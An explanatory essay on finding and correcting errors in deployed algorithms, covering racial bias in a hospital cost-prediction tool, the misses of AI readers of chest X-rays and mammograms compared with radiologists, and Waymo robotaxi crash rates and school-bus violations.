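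Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, claims and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, covering 2013 to 2015, so they could compare each score with the patient's later costs and health. The algorithm looked fair when judged by cost. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and white patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, with more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. At the 97th percentile, above which the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8.

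The two results fit together because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less, on average, than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of it cannot explain the gap. The study points to obstacles such as transport, work and childcare, and to distrust and discrimination in dealings between doctors and Black patients. Researchers had known for at least two decades that less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so a designer who asked what cost leaves out could have anticipated the fault.

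The error was hard for patients to detect, because someone who is not offered a place in a programme may not know that a score exists.

### Changing the label

To estimate the size of the distortion, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No working algorithm achieved the higher figure, and the simulation relied on illnesses recorded in the year being predicted, which a real algorithm cannot know in advance.

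The researchers then trained three new algorithms on the hospital's data, changing only the label. The table describes the patients in the top 3% of each algorithm's scores.

| Label | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
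| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share but made the algorithm worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a hospital that runs the programme to save money. According to the study, however, these programmes mainly prevent medical crises and do not reduce costs overall, so the middle label may better match what a hospital wants to avoid.

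The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients nationwide. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers suggested a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The inputs and the training process stayed the same. If a manufacturer releases such a change, it can reach every hospital that uses the product.

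Doctors had corrected much less. The hospital asked them to consider the programme for any patient whose score was above the 55th percentile, and 19.2% of the patients who eventually enrolled were Black. Picking patients at random from the same score bands would have produced 18.3%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions from each band would have produced 26.9%. An audit that compares thousands of patients can reveal that Black patients with a given score are, on average, sicker than white ones, but a doctor who considers one patient at a time has little chance of noticing this.

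### Mullainathan's comparison with employers

Sendhil Mullainathan, an economist who co-wrote the study, compared it in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019) with a 2004 study of hiring that he had carried out with the economist Marianne Bertrand. They answered real job advertisements with fictitious résumés, randomly giving half of them distinctively Black names. Before they had any data, they spent months writing a large bank of résumés, collecting advertisements every day, faxing applications and setting up telephone numbers with voicemail. Résumés with white names got 50% more calls from employers.

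Mullainathan describes the health-care audit, by contrast, as a statistical exercise, equivalent to running the algorithm on hundreds of thousands of patients and comparing the results by race. He also finds the algorithm's bias easier to correct. The résumé study found bias on average but did not show that any particular firm was at fault, and training managers to overcome unconscious bias seems to have a modest effect at best. For the algorithm, his team and the manufacturer had each already built a prototype fix.

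The claim is about how easily people can find and remove bias, which is separate from how much bias there is. On the amount of bias, a news report reposted by the AI Incident Database (2019) quotes the computer scientist Rayid Ghani, whose team had compared algorithms with human decision-makers in public health, criminal justice and education. According to Ghani, the algorithms were biased, but less so than the people. His analyses were unpublished, so other researchers could not check them.

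Part of Mullainathan's contrast comes from the researchers' different access. The résumé test worked on employers who had not agreed to take part. The health-care audit needed a hospital to share its patients' scores and records, and without them the researchers would also have had to devise a test from outside. An employer that opened its files would make its managers' bias easier to measure. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that works for both kinds of decision. It tests for decisions that favour members of one group over similarly qualified members of another, whether or not anyone explicitly considered group membership.

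Human bias is hard to measure, even with good records. One standard method, the outcome test, compares how often decisions about each group prove justified, such as how often police searches find something illegal. Gaebler and Goel (2025) applied it to California police stops in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, and it indicated discrimination against white people in a third of the large agencies. That result was so implausible that it cast doubt on the test's other findings. They then used a test that also compares how often officers act against each group, and found consistent evidence of discrimination against racial minorities. Nobody can repeat those stops with only the driver's race changed, but a tester can rerun a program that way, as Volokh pointed out.

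### Locating the source of a disparity

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), by Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, bases a legal argument on this advantage. Under American law, a hiring gap between groups does not by itself prove that an employer discriminated, since the applicants may have differed on average for other reasons. A court has to find out how and why the employer chose as it did, but managers may lie about their reasons or not know them.

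The argument depends on separating two programs. A *trainer* learns from past cases and produces a *screener*, which then scores each new applicant. Nobody can work out what a screener will do by reading its code, so investigators have to run it. But they can also examine the choices that people made when they set up the trainer:

- which outcome it should predict
- which facts about each applicant it could use
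- which past cases it learned from

Investigators can test each choice as a possible source of the gap. If none explains it, the cause may lie outside the decision, for instance in schools that prepared some applicants badly.

In the hospital's case, this procedure traces the bias to the label. The algorithm did not receive patients' race, and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups, so the gap in illness came from the decision to predict cost. Excluding race from the inputs did not prevent the bias, and Kleinberg and colleagues argue that it can make bias harder to correct. For example, if teachers write weaker recommendation letters for Black students than the students deserve, only an algorithm with access to race can learn that those students do better at college than their letters suggest.

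This evidence is available only if someone keeps it. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require developers to store every component of an algorithm, including the training data, and make it available for examination. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. Mullainathan accepts the same condition. He calls for "proper regulation", including a well-funded agency with trained auditors, and says the United States lacks it. His claim is therefore narrower than his title, because it covers only algorithms whose makers keep records and let auditors see them.

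### Errors that an audit can miss

The first obstacle to an audit is access, because most widely used algorithms are proprietary. Obermeyer and colleagues note that outside researchers can often document a disparity but seldom explain it. Their own audit also needed each patient's race, which the hospital had on record although the algorithm did not use it.

An auditor with full access can still measure the wrong thing. In 2016, the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten of the most widely used algorithms of this kind, including the one in the study, by how accurately they predicted cost. Even done carefully, that test could not reveal that cost was the wrong quantity to predict. Someone had to suspect this first and then compare cost with a separate measure of illness.

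Another objection is to comparing algorithms with individual people. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness and machine learning, argues that algorithms seldom replace one person deciding alone. Organisations usually make hiring, lending and welfare decisions, and they have rules, stated reasons and ways to challenge a result because individual people are biased and hard to understand. When software replaces caseworkers, claimants can lose the person they would have told about a mistake.

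The chapter describes an automated system that decided whether sick people qualified for a state-paid caregiver. One question was about foot problems. An assessor recorded that a claimant had none, because the claimant was an amputee. A human decision-maker would have understood this at once, but the form had no place for it. An audit that compares average results between groups could easily miss such an error. Appeals have the opposite weakness. As Robodebt showed, they can correct one person's result while leaving the rule in place. An organisation needs both audits and appeals to catch both kinds of error.

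### What happened to the product

The study did not name the algorithm, but the press soon identified it as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group. On 25 October 2019, New York's health and financial regulators wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive. As Government Technology reported, they told the company to show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using it.

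UnitedHealth responded that the researchers had confirmed the model was "highly predictive of cost", according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. The model did predict cost well, but predicting cost was what caused the bias. The company added that the score was only one consideration and that the doctor's knowledge of the patient mattered most, but doctors at the hospital in the study had barely changed the result. Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst, objected that the study covered only one medical centre and asked whether the fault lay in the tool or in its use. The manufacturer's own national analysis found the same disparity in the scores, which largely answers her first point, but it does not show how other hospitals used the scores.

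The 84% reduction is a test result and doesn't show that the repair reached patients. Obermeyer and colleagues wrote that they hoped to include the improvements in a future round of development. In December 2019, Mullainathan reported that many health systems had accepted his team's offer of free help in building an unbiased algorithm. Neither the study nor his article describes a corrected version being used to choose patients, or measures whether more Black patients then got care. Even a prompt release would not have made up for the years of extra help that earlier patients had missed.

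Repairing Impact Pro would also have left its competitors' algorithms unchanged. Mullainathan said in PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* that he found it "truly inconceivable" that other companies' algorithms did not have the same problem. Eight large insurers, two hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment on the findings for Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Firms that choose the same label can produce correlated errors without sharing any code, and each firm then has to repair its own algorithm.

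### Why language models may be harder to repair

Kleinberg and colleagues limited their argument to screening algorithms that predict a stated outcome, and noted that other kinds would need their own analysis. Language models, which people now also use to rank job applicants and summarise medical records, meet the conditions less well. Testing them for bias can take even less work than Mullainathan's audit, because anyone with access can change the name on a résumé and run the model again thousands of times. But Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, caution that most aspects of ethnicity are harder to vary than a name, so such experiments can underestimate discrimination.

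The cause of a bias is likely to be harder to find in a language model. The model learns from a vast amount of text and usually from people's ratings of its answers, so there may be no single choice, like the use of cost, that an engineer can replace. Developers can retrain the model until changing a person's name makes no difference, yet it may still treat people differently because of their address or way of writing. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, says that algorithms are often, though not always, easier to explain and correct than people. A hospital could recover some of that advantage by asking a language model for a specific prediction, such as how many chronic conditions a patient will have next year, instead of a general judgement about who deserves help. It could then compare the predictions with later medical records, separately for Black and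 white patients, much as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

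## Reading X-rays and mammograms: equal accuracy, different mistakes

A hospital that predicts its patients' illnesses for the coming year can check those predictions against patient records at the end of the year. But if a radiologist or an AI system misses a tumour on a scan, the mistake may stay hidden for years, until the patient falls ill or has another scan. Researchers still have unusually good evidence about such errors, because they can give AI and radiologists the same images and compare what each missed.

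Two numbers describe how well a reader performs. *Sensitivity* is the share of abnormal images that the reader flags, and *specificity* is the share of normal images that the reader clears. Suppose 1,000 women have mammograms (X-rays of the breast) and 10 of them have cancer. A reader who flags 8 of those 10 has a sensitivity of 80%. If the same reader clears 970 of the 990 women without cancer, the specificity is about 98%. The reader has missed 2 cancers and raised 20 false alarms, an error rate of 2.2%. A program that cleared every woman would miss all 10 cancers but have an error rate of only 1%.

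As with the parking fines, the misses are the errors that are harder to notice. A woman whose cancer the reader missed gets a letter saying that no cancer was found, while a healthy woman whom the reader flags has more tests, which usually clear her.

AI systems typically give each image a score, and the people who install them choose the score above which an image counts as suspicious. Lowering this threshold catches more disease but also causes more false alarms.

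### Chest X-rays in four Danish hospitals

Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting*, estimated how many normal chest X-rays a commercial AI tool could report without a radiologist. They used one X-ray from each of 1,961 adults who visited four Danish hospitals in the first 12 days of January 2020. Two chest radiologists, who did not see the tool's output, judged 1,231 of the images abnormal and 730 normal. The researchers tried three thresholds. The numbers of missed images below are calculated from the sensitivities.

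| Sensitivity of the AI | Abnormal images missed, of 1,231 | Normal images cleared, of 730 |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | about 1 | 179 (24.5%) |
| 99.0% | about 12 | 344 (47.1%) |
| 98.0% | about 25 | 385 (52.7%) |

The hospitals' own radiologists had missed far more in their everyday reports, describing 158 of the abnormal images as normal (a sensitivity of 87.2%). To compare the AI's misses with theirs, the researchers set its threshold so that it also missed 158. One radiologist then graded every miss without knowing whether the AI or a radiologist had made it. The Radiological Society of North America's announcement *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) defines the three grades. A miss was critical if the radiologist would have telephoned the referring doctor at once, checked whether someone had already acted on the finding, or explicitly asked for follow-up imaging.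 It was clinically significant if the radiologist would have expected some action, and insignificant if the finding belonged in the report but required no action.

| Severity of the miss | AI | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 27 | 14 |
| Clinically significant | 51 | 44 |
| Clinically insignificant | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 158 | 158 |

The AI and the radiologists have the same sensitivity, but the AI's misses are worse. If a critical miss counts as ten units of harm, a significant one as one and an insignificant one as zero, the AI's misses total 321 units and the radiologists' 184. If critical and significant misses count equally, at one unit each, the totals are 78 and 58. Only the difference in critical misses was too large to attribute to chance. One radiologist graded the misses by judging what each finding called for, and nobody measured what happened to the patients.

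In the same announcement, Louis Plesner explains that radiologists interpret an image in light of the patient's situation and the AI does not. A radiologist who knows that a patient has been coughing blood will presumably search hardest for possible causes, and so will tend to overlook less important findings.

A hospital that knows about this pattern can allow for it by setting the AI to a higher sensitivity. Plesner and colleagues found that at sensitivities of 95.4% or more, the AI made no more critical misses than the reports did. At 98%, it could have reported about a fifth of all the chest X-rays by itself. A hospital that required the AI only to match its radiologists' sensitivity would have accepted nearly twice as many critical misses. The adjustable threshold is an advantage of the AI, since radiologists can't raise their sensitivity by exactly eight percentage points on request.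 The tool is at least two years old, and newer ones may have a different pattern, but a buyer can find out only by grading how serious the misses are as well as counting them.

### The MASAI trial of breast screening

The best evidence on mammograms comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a randomised trial in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for the 105,934 women who joined between April 2021 and December 2022. For half of them, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in many European programmes. For the other half, an AI system estimated the risk of cancer from the images. One radiologist read the lower-risk mammograms and two read the higher-risk ones, with the AI's output to help them.

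Radiologists in the AI group made about 44% fewer readings, according to the trial's earlier reports. Lund University, where trial leader Kristina Lång works, says that AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers. Finding more cancers does not necessarily mean missing fewer harmful ones, because screening can also find slow-growing tumours that would have caused no trouble for years. The researchers therefore waited to count *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening.

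There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The trial's main purpose was to check that AI did not raise this rate by more than 20%, a limit the researchers had set in advance. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the upper end was just below the limit. Some reports, including Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), presented the result as a 12% reduction. But the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, and Gommers and colleagues claim only that the rate was not inferior.

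Sensitivity was clearly higher with AI, at 80.5% against 73.8%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, so it can rise without any interval cancer being prevented. Suppose screening finds 74 cancers and another 26 appear later as interval cancers, a sensitivity of 74%. If AI finds 20 more slow-growing tumours and the same 26 women still fall ill, sensitivity rises to 94 out of 120, or 78%. AI may have prevented some interval cancers in Sweden, where the AI group had fewer invasive ones (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48). The researchers present those differences as descriptive and don't claim that they are more than chance.

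### Why interval cancers reveal misses slowly

Interval cancers tend to be aggressive, which is why Lång calls their frequency a central measure of a screening test. But they are a slow way to notice an AI system's mistakes. The last women joined MASAI in December 2022, and the results on interval cancers came out in January 2026. A hospital that updated its AI software today might wait as long to learn whether the update had made the software worse.

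Interval cancers are also rare, so a change in their rate is hard to tell from chance. Data from more than 100,000 women were not enough to establish whether AI had reduced it. An interval cancer also doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake. Some tumours grow quickly after a mammogram on which nothing was visible, while others left faint signs that a reader could have caught. A missed tumour that grows slowly may cause no symptoms before the next screening, and if it is found then, it is counted as a successful detection.

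For the woman herself, doctors cannot fully correct the error once it is detected. They can treat the cancer, but it has already had months to grow.

At least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial did not test what would happen if no person looked at the images. A radiologist could still find a cancer on an image that the AI had rated as low risk. The researchers said their results do not support replacing health professionals, according to AJMC, a journal on managed health care. The trial also covered a single round of screening with experienced readers. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a larger British trial is enrolling 700,000 women at 30 sites to test a further step, replacing the second reader with software.

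### Clearing images without a radiologist

A trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested the step that MASAI left out. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes how Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues applied two procedures to the mammograms of the same 31,301 women. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In the other, an AI system scored each examination from 1 to 10 and classified those scoring 1 to 7 as normal. Two radiologists then read the rest with the AI's help.

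The AI procedure cleared 19,917 examinations without a human reading them and cut the number of readings by 63.6%. It found 228 cancers, compared with 198 for the standard procedure. It also recalled more women for further tests (5.5%, compared with 4.8%). Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that this increase stayed within the limit set for the trial, but OncoDaily reports that it did not. If the limit was a relative increase of 5%, as OncoDaily says, then OncoDaily must be right, because the recall rate rose by almost 15%.

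The standard procedure found cancers in 11 of the 19,917 unread examinations, or about one in 1,800. Radiologists made 39,834 readings to find those 11, about 3,600 for each cancer, compared with about 100 for each cancer they found in the examinations that the AI passed on to them. Where radiologists are scarce, this is a strong argument for letting the AI clear the easy cases and giving people more time for the others.

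The number of cancers that go unread depends on the threshold. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* simulated leaving some examinations unread, using 2,652 stored examinations, 653 of them with cancer. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* did the same for 99,489 women in Norway's screening programme.

| | Scores cleared unread | Reading saved | Known cancers cleared |
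|---|---|---|---|
| Early simulation | 1 to 2 | 17% | 1% |
| Early simulation | 1 to 5 | 47% | 7% |
| Norwegian simulation | 1 to 5 | 55.4% | 2.2% (15 of 688) |
| Norwegian simulation | 1 to 7 | 70.8% | 3.1% (21 of 688) |
| Córdoba trial | 1 to 7 | 63.6% | 4.4% (11 of 252) |

The rows come from different groups of women, so they can't be used to rank the systems. The Norwegian percentages count only cancers that radiologists found at screening, so they exclude any that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

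The same gap affects a recent study of chest X-rays. In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran a silent trial at five British hospital sites, in which the AI processed 63,083 images without affecting anyone's care. It called 12,422 of them normal. Experts examined the cases in which the radiologist's report disagreed and found 31 clinically significant misses. The researchers express this as 0.05% of all images. For a patient whose X-ray the AI has cleared, the more relevant figure is 31 out of 12,422, or about one in 400. Both figures count only misses that a radiologist had caught, and nobody would have caught those in routine use without a radiologist.

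European regulators have nevertheless begun to let AI report normal scans without a radiologist. In 2022, ChestLink received EU clearance to do this for chest X-rays. The Verge's *First autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU* notes that two American radiology bodies had objected to such tools in 2020, because AI programs often did worse on patients from outside the places where the programs were developed. In September 2026, the Berlin company Vara announced the first such approval for mammograms. Its software may report clearly normal screening examinations alone, but at least one radiologist must read every other examination. American practice is more cautious. A product from Aidoc (2026) that drafts chest X-ray reports won a US designation meant to speed its development, but leaves final approval to clinicians.

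The evidence behind Vara's approval is weaker than the size of its main study suggests. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that this study, PRAIM, tested AI as an aid to double reading. It covered 463,094 women in Germany and found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Vara also paid for the study, according to MedTech Dive. The Córdoba trial is more direct evidence about reading without people, but it tested another company's product.

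Vara credits the approval to a monitoring system called ATMON. At each clinic, ATMON tracks changes in equipment, daily performance signals, the share of women recalled and the number of cancers found. If these move outside set limits, it returns the clinic to full human reading. This is a safeguard against sudden failures, such as the AI badly handling images from a new mammography machine.

It is much worse at detecting a small, steady loss. A clinic that screens 2,000 women a month and finds 6.7 cancers per 1,000 would find about 13 a month. If the AI began causing one cancer in ten to be missed, the shortfall would stand out from chance monthly variation only after the clinic had screened enough women to expect about 400 cancers. That would take about 60,000 women and two and a half years. Pooling data from many clinics would shorten the wait if the fault affected them all.

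### Whether AI and radiologists miss different cancers

A second reader helps only to the extent that the two readers miss different cancers. If each misses 20 of 100 cancers and their misses are unrelated, the pair together will miss only about 4. If both miss the same 20 faint tumours, the second reader adds nothing.

In Córdoba, each procedure found cancers that the other missed. Together they found 252 cancers. Both found 174, only the standard procedure found 24, and only the AI procedure found 54. Of the 24, the AI had cleared 11 without a radiologist reading them. Radiologists saw the other 13 with the AI's help and did not recall the women. Nine of the 11 unread cancers were in tomosynthesis examinations, which build a layered image of the breast from several X-rays, although fewer than half of the women had that type. Given this pattern, a screening programme could have radiologists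 read all tomosynthesis examinations and let the AI clear ordinary mammograms. Eleven cases are few, but examination type is the kind of visible feature that makes errors predictable.

The same counts can be used to estimate roughly how many cancers both procedures missed. The standard procedure found 174 of the 228 cancers that the AI procedure found, or 76%. If the two procedures' misses were unrelated, the standard procedure would also have found 76% of all the cancers present. That implies a total of about 259, of which both procedures missed about 7. The number missed is probably higher, because a tumour that is hard for one reader to see is often hard for another.

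In the Danish X-rays, the AI and the radiologist's report both missed a barely visible rib fracture, but only the report missed a patient's enlarged lymph nodes. In another patient, the radiologist suspected a tumour that resembled a harmless thickening of the lung's lining and ordered a CT scan, while the AI, at its 98% setting, cleared the image.

When two readers make different mistakes, the weaker one can improve the stronger one's results. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* describes a test on stored mammograms in which the AI alone was slightly worse than the average radiologist. When the AI decided the clearly normal cases and referred or flagged the rest, the AI and radiologists together did better than either alone.

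| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Average radiologist alone | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI clears normal cases and assists with the rest | 89.8% | 94.4% |

The arrangement works because the AI is more often right when its confidence scores are higher, so the cases it decides are mostly ones it gets right. However, the results come from old images, and radiologists may work differently when a program has already sorted their cases.

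Removing a reader also removes the earliest check for mistakes. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the process in Germany, where two radiologists read each mammogram independently and discuss it with a head radiologist if either finds it suspicious. One radiologist can therefore catch a cancer the other missed before the woman gets her result. If software alone clears the image, a missed cancer may not be found until she notices a lump or has her next screening two years later.

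### Searching stored images for old misses

Defenders of automation can answer that human misses go unnoticed too. The Danish radiologists overlooked 158 abnormal images, and researchers discovered this only by having the images read again, because nothing in the original reports indicated it. In Córdoba, two radiologists working without AI missed 54 cancers that the other procedure found.

AI can also help find such misses while taking little of a radiologist's time. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, researchers ran software over 25,104 chest X-rays that radiologists at two institutions had already reported. The software's results differed from 5,289 of the reports. An outside radiologist reviewed all of these in under five hours, at about three seconds each, and found 47 X-rays with clinically relevant findings that the reports had left out. More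 than 99% of the differences were false or unimportant. A hospital could run this check on the day of the scan, while there is still time to act.

It is less clear that a machine's own misses are easier to search for. Hospitals store the images whether a person or a machine reads them. But a machine also scores every image, and hospitals can run a later version on all the images that an earlier one cleared. Running the same version again would only repeat its mistakes, and a different model may share some of them. The most reliable check is to have a person read a sample of the cleared images. At the rate in Córdoba, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 0.5 missed cancers on average, so a programme would learn more by sampling the images with scores just below the threshold.

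Researchers have also re-examined the earlier mammograms of women who later had interval cancers. Green Prophet's *AI is finding cancer tumors faster* (2026) reports a University of California, Los Angeles review of such studies, in which AI flagged between 5% and 78% of these cancers, depending on the system and the method. Hannah Milch, one of the reviewers, warns that finding a cancer in hindsight is very different from showing that AI would have led to an earlier diagnosis. These studies start with women known to have cancer, whereas a programme that searched its whole archive would have to recall many healthy women to find them.

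When a search finds a pattern in a model's errors, engineers can often reduce those errors. SimonMed (2026), an American imaging company, says that an experimental model found 62.6% of the small lung growths called nodules on the company's chest X-rays, and 80.8% after further training on more than 150,000 of its own examinations. Specificity fell modestly. These figures come from the company's own announcement of a test on past scans.

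A flaw in a shared program can affect every clinic that uses it, just as a repair can. Vara says that more than 60% of Germany's screening programme runs on its software, though other statements from the company give lower figures. German clinics do not yet let the software clear images alone. If they did, every clinic using it would miss any type of tumour it could not detect. Even after the software was retrained, the clinics would have to run the new version on their old mammograms and call women back, some of them years after a normal result.

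## Robotaxis: fewer crashes, unfamiliar failures

In several American cities, a shared program drives fleets of taxis with nobody at the wheel. The largest robotaxi operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers do, but they make some mistakes that people rarely make. Few of those mistakes have hurt anyone, so they barely affect the crash rate.

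### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, compared Waymo's crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers in the same cities, across eleven types of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer collisions with a reported injury between vehicles at intersections, the biggest reduction of any type. They were not significantly worse than human drivers in any type.

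The newest figures run to June 2026 and cover more than 270 million miles in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. The table shows Waymo's published rate of serious crashes per million miles.

| | Waymo | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| All five cities | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Phoenix | 0.01 | 0.10 |
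| San Francisco | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| Los Angeles | 0.00 | 0.15 |

At the human rate, 270 million miles would have produced about 57 serious crashes. A 95% reduction leaves about three.

Nobody can observe how people would have driven those same miles, so researchers have to estimate it:

1. They take human crashes from police records and divide them by the state's estimate of miles driven.
2. They correct for differences in vehicles and roads, and for crashes that nobody reported to the police.
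3. They give more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most.
4. They count Waymo's own crashes, whoever was at fault, from reports that operators must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety.

The third step can change the answer a lot. Suppose people have 4 crashes per million miles downtown and 1 in the suburbs. If they drive a fifth of their miles downtown, their average is 1.6. A robotaxi fleet that drives four-fifths of its miles downtown should instead be compared with a human rate of 3.4.

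Critics point out that Waymo's employees wrote the peer-reviewed study and that Waymo publishes the later figures itself. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates call the data incomplete. Outsiders can check the crashes against federal reports, using files that Waymo (2025) releases to link the two, but they depend on the company for the mileage.

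Insurance claims provide a second measure. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than among drivers overall. Compared with people driving the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Waymo also worked on that study, with the reinsurer Swiss Re. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the mileage problem by comparing only the mix of crash types. Its results fit Waymo's findings about which crashes fell most but cannot confirm how far the overall rate fell.

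Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The record also provides little evidence about deaths, which Waymo combines with serious injuries. Roughly 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower, a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles with no deaths, 395 million with one, or 525 million with two. A fair comparison would probably require even more miles, because the national rate includes fast rural roads, where crashes are deadlier than in cities.

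### Why the cars passed school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for buses like this in Austin, Texas, and then drove on while children were getting on or off.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the behaviour to an interaction between two software features. One was designed to keep cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The other, introduced in a release dated 20 August 2025, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Together, they could cause the software to classify a waiting car as an obstruction to the bus, and the car would move off to clear the way.

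Waymo could have foreseen the situation more easily than the cause. The school bus rule is well known, and the company could have tested each new release with a parked school bus flashing its lights. But the feature for priority vehicles had been in the software before August without producing this behaviour, and an engineer who reviewed only the new prediction method might have had no reason to think of school buses.

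On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring picked up a car that slowed to 5 mph and went on, but the company's engineers only later recognised this as the first known instance. The public learned of the problem from a video of a similar incident in Atlanta, and NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October. The Atlanta case also prompted the Austin school district to search its own recordings. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that no bus driver had reported anything. By 20 November, the district had counted 19 violations.

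It could count them because it had fitted cameras to all 519 of its buses in 2024. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, observes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the reports from Atlanta depended on someone catching a car as it passed a bus. He asks whether other companies would know of such behaviour before a public scandal. In a city without cameras on its buses, people outside the company usually wouldn't find out that a car had passed a bus if it hit nobody.

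Waymo acted fast once its engineers had found the cause in October. On 30 October it decided to release a fix ahead of its normal schedule, and it updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known case. The formal recall followed on 10 December and required no further installation.

### Violations after the update

Austin ISD complained in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) that five of the 19 violations came after Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place. In one of the five, a car drove past a bus while a student was still in the road. These five are weak evidence that the correction failed, because some cars may still have been running the old software until 17 November.

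Later violations are harder to explain that way. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test in early December. More violations followed that month, and by mid-January the total had reached 24. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* describes a further case on 25 March 2026.

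The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot impose rules, examined a violation from 12 January. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026) gives the preliminary findings. The Waymo car had no passenger and was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars: was this a school bus with active signals? The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus.

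The software fault described in the recall may therefore have played no part in that violation. The car correctly stopped, waited and requested human help, then passed illegally because the human gave it the wrong answer. Correcting the August fault could not prevent this kind of error. Human help could also produce correlated errors if one office gave wrong answers to many cars.

Some earlier violations may also have had other causes. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. But *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, three months before the faulty release.

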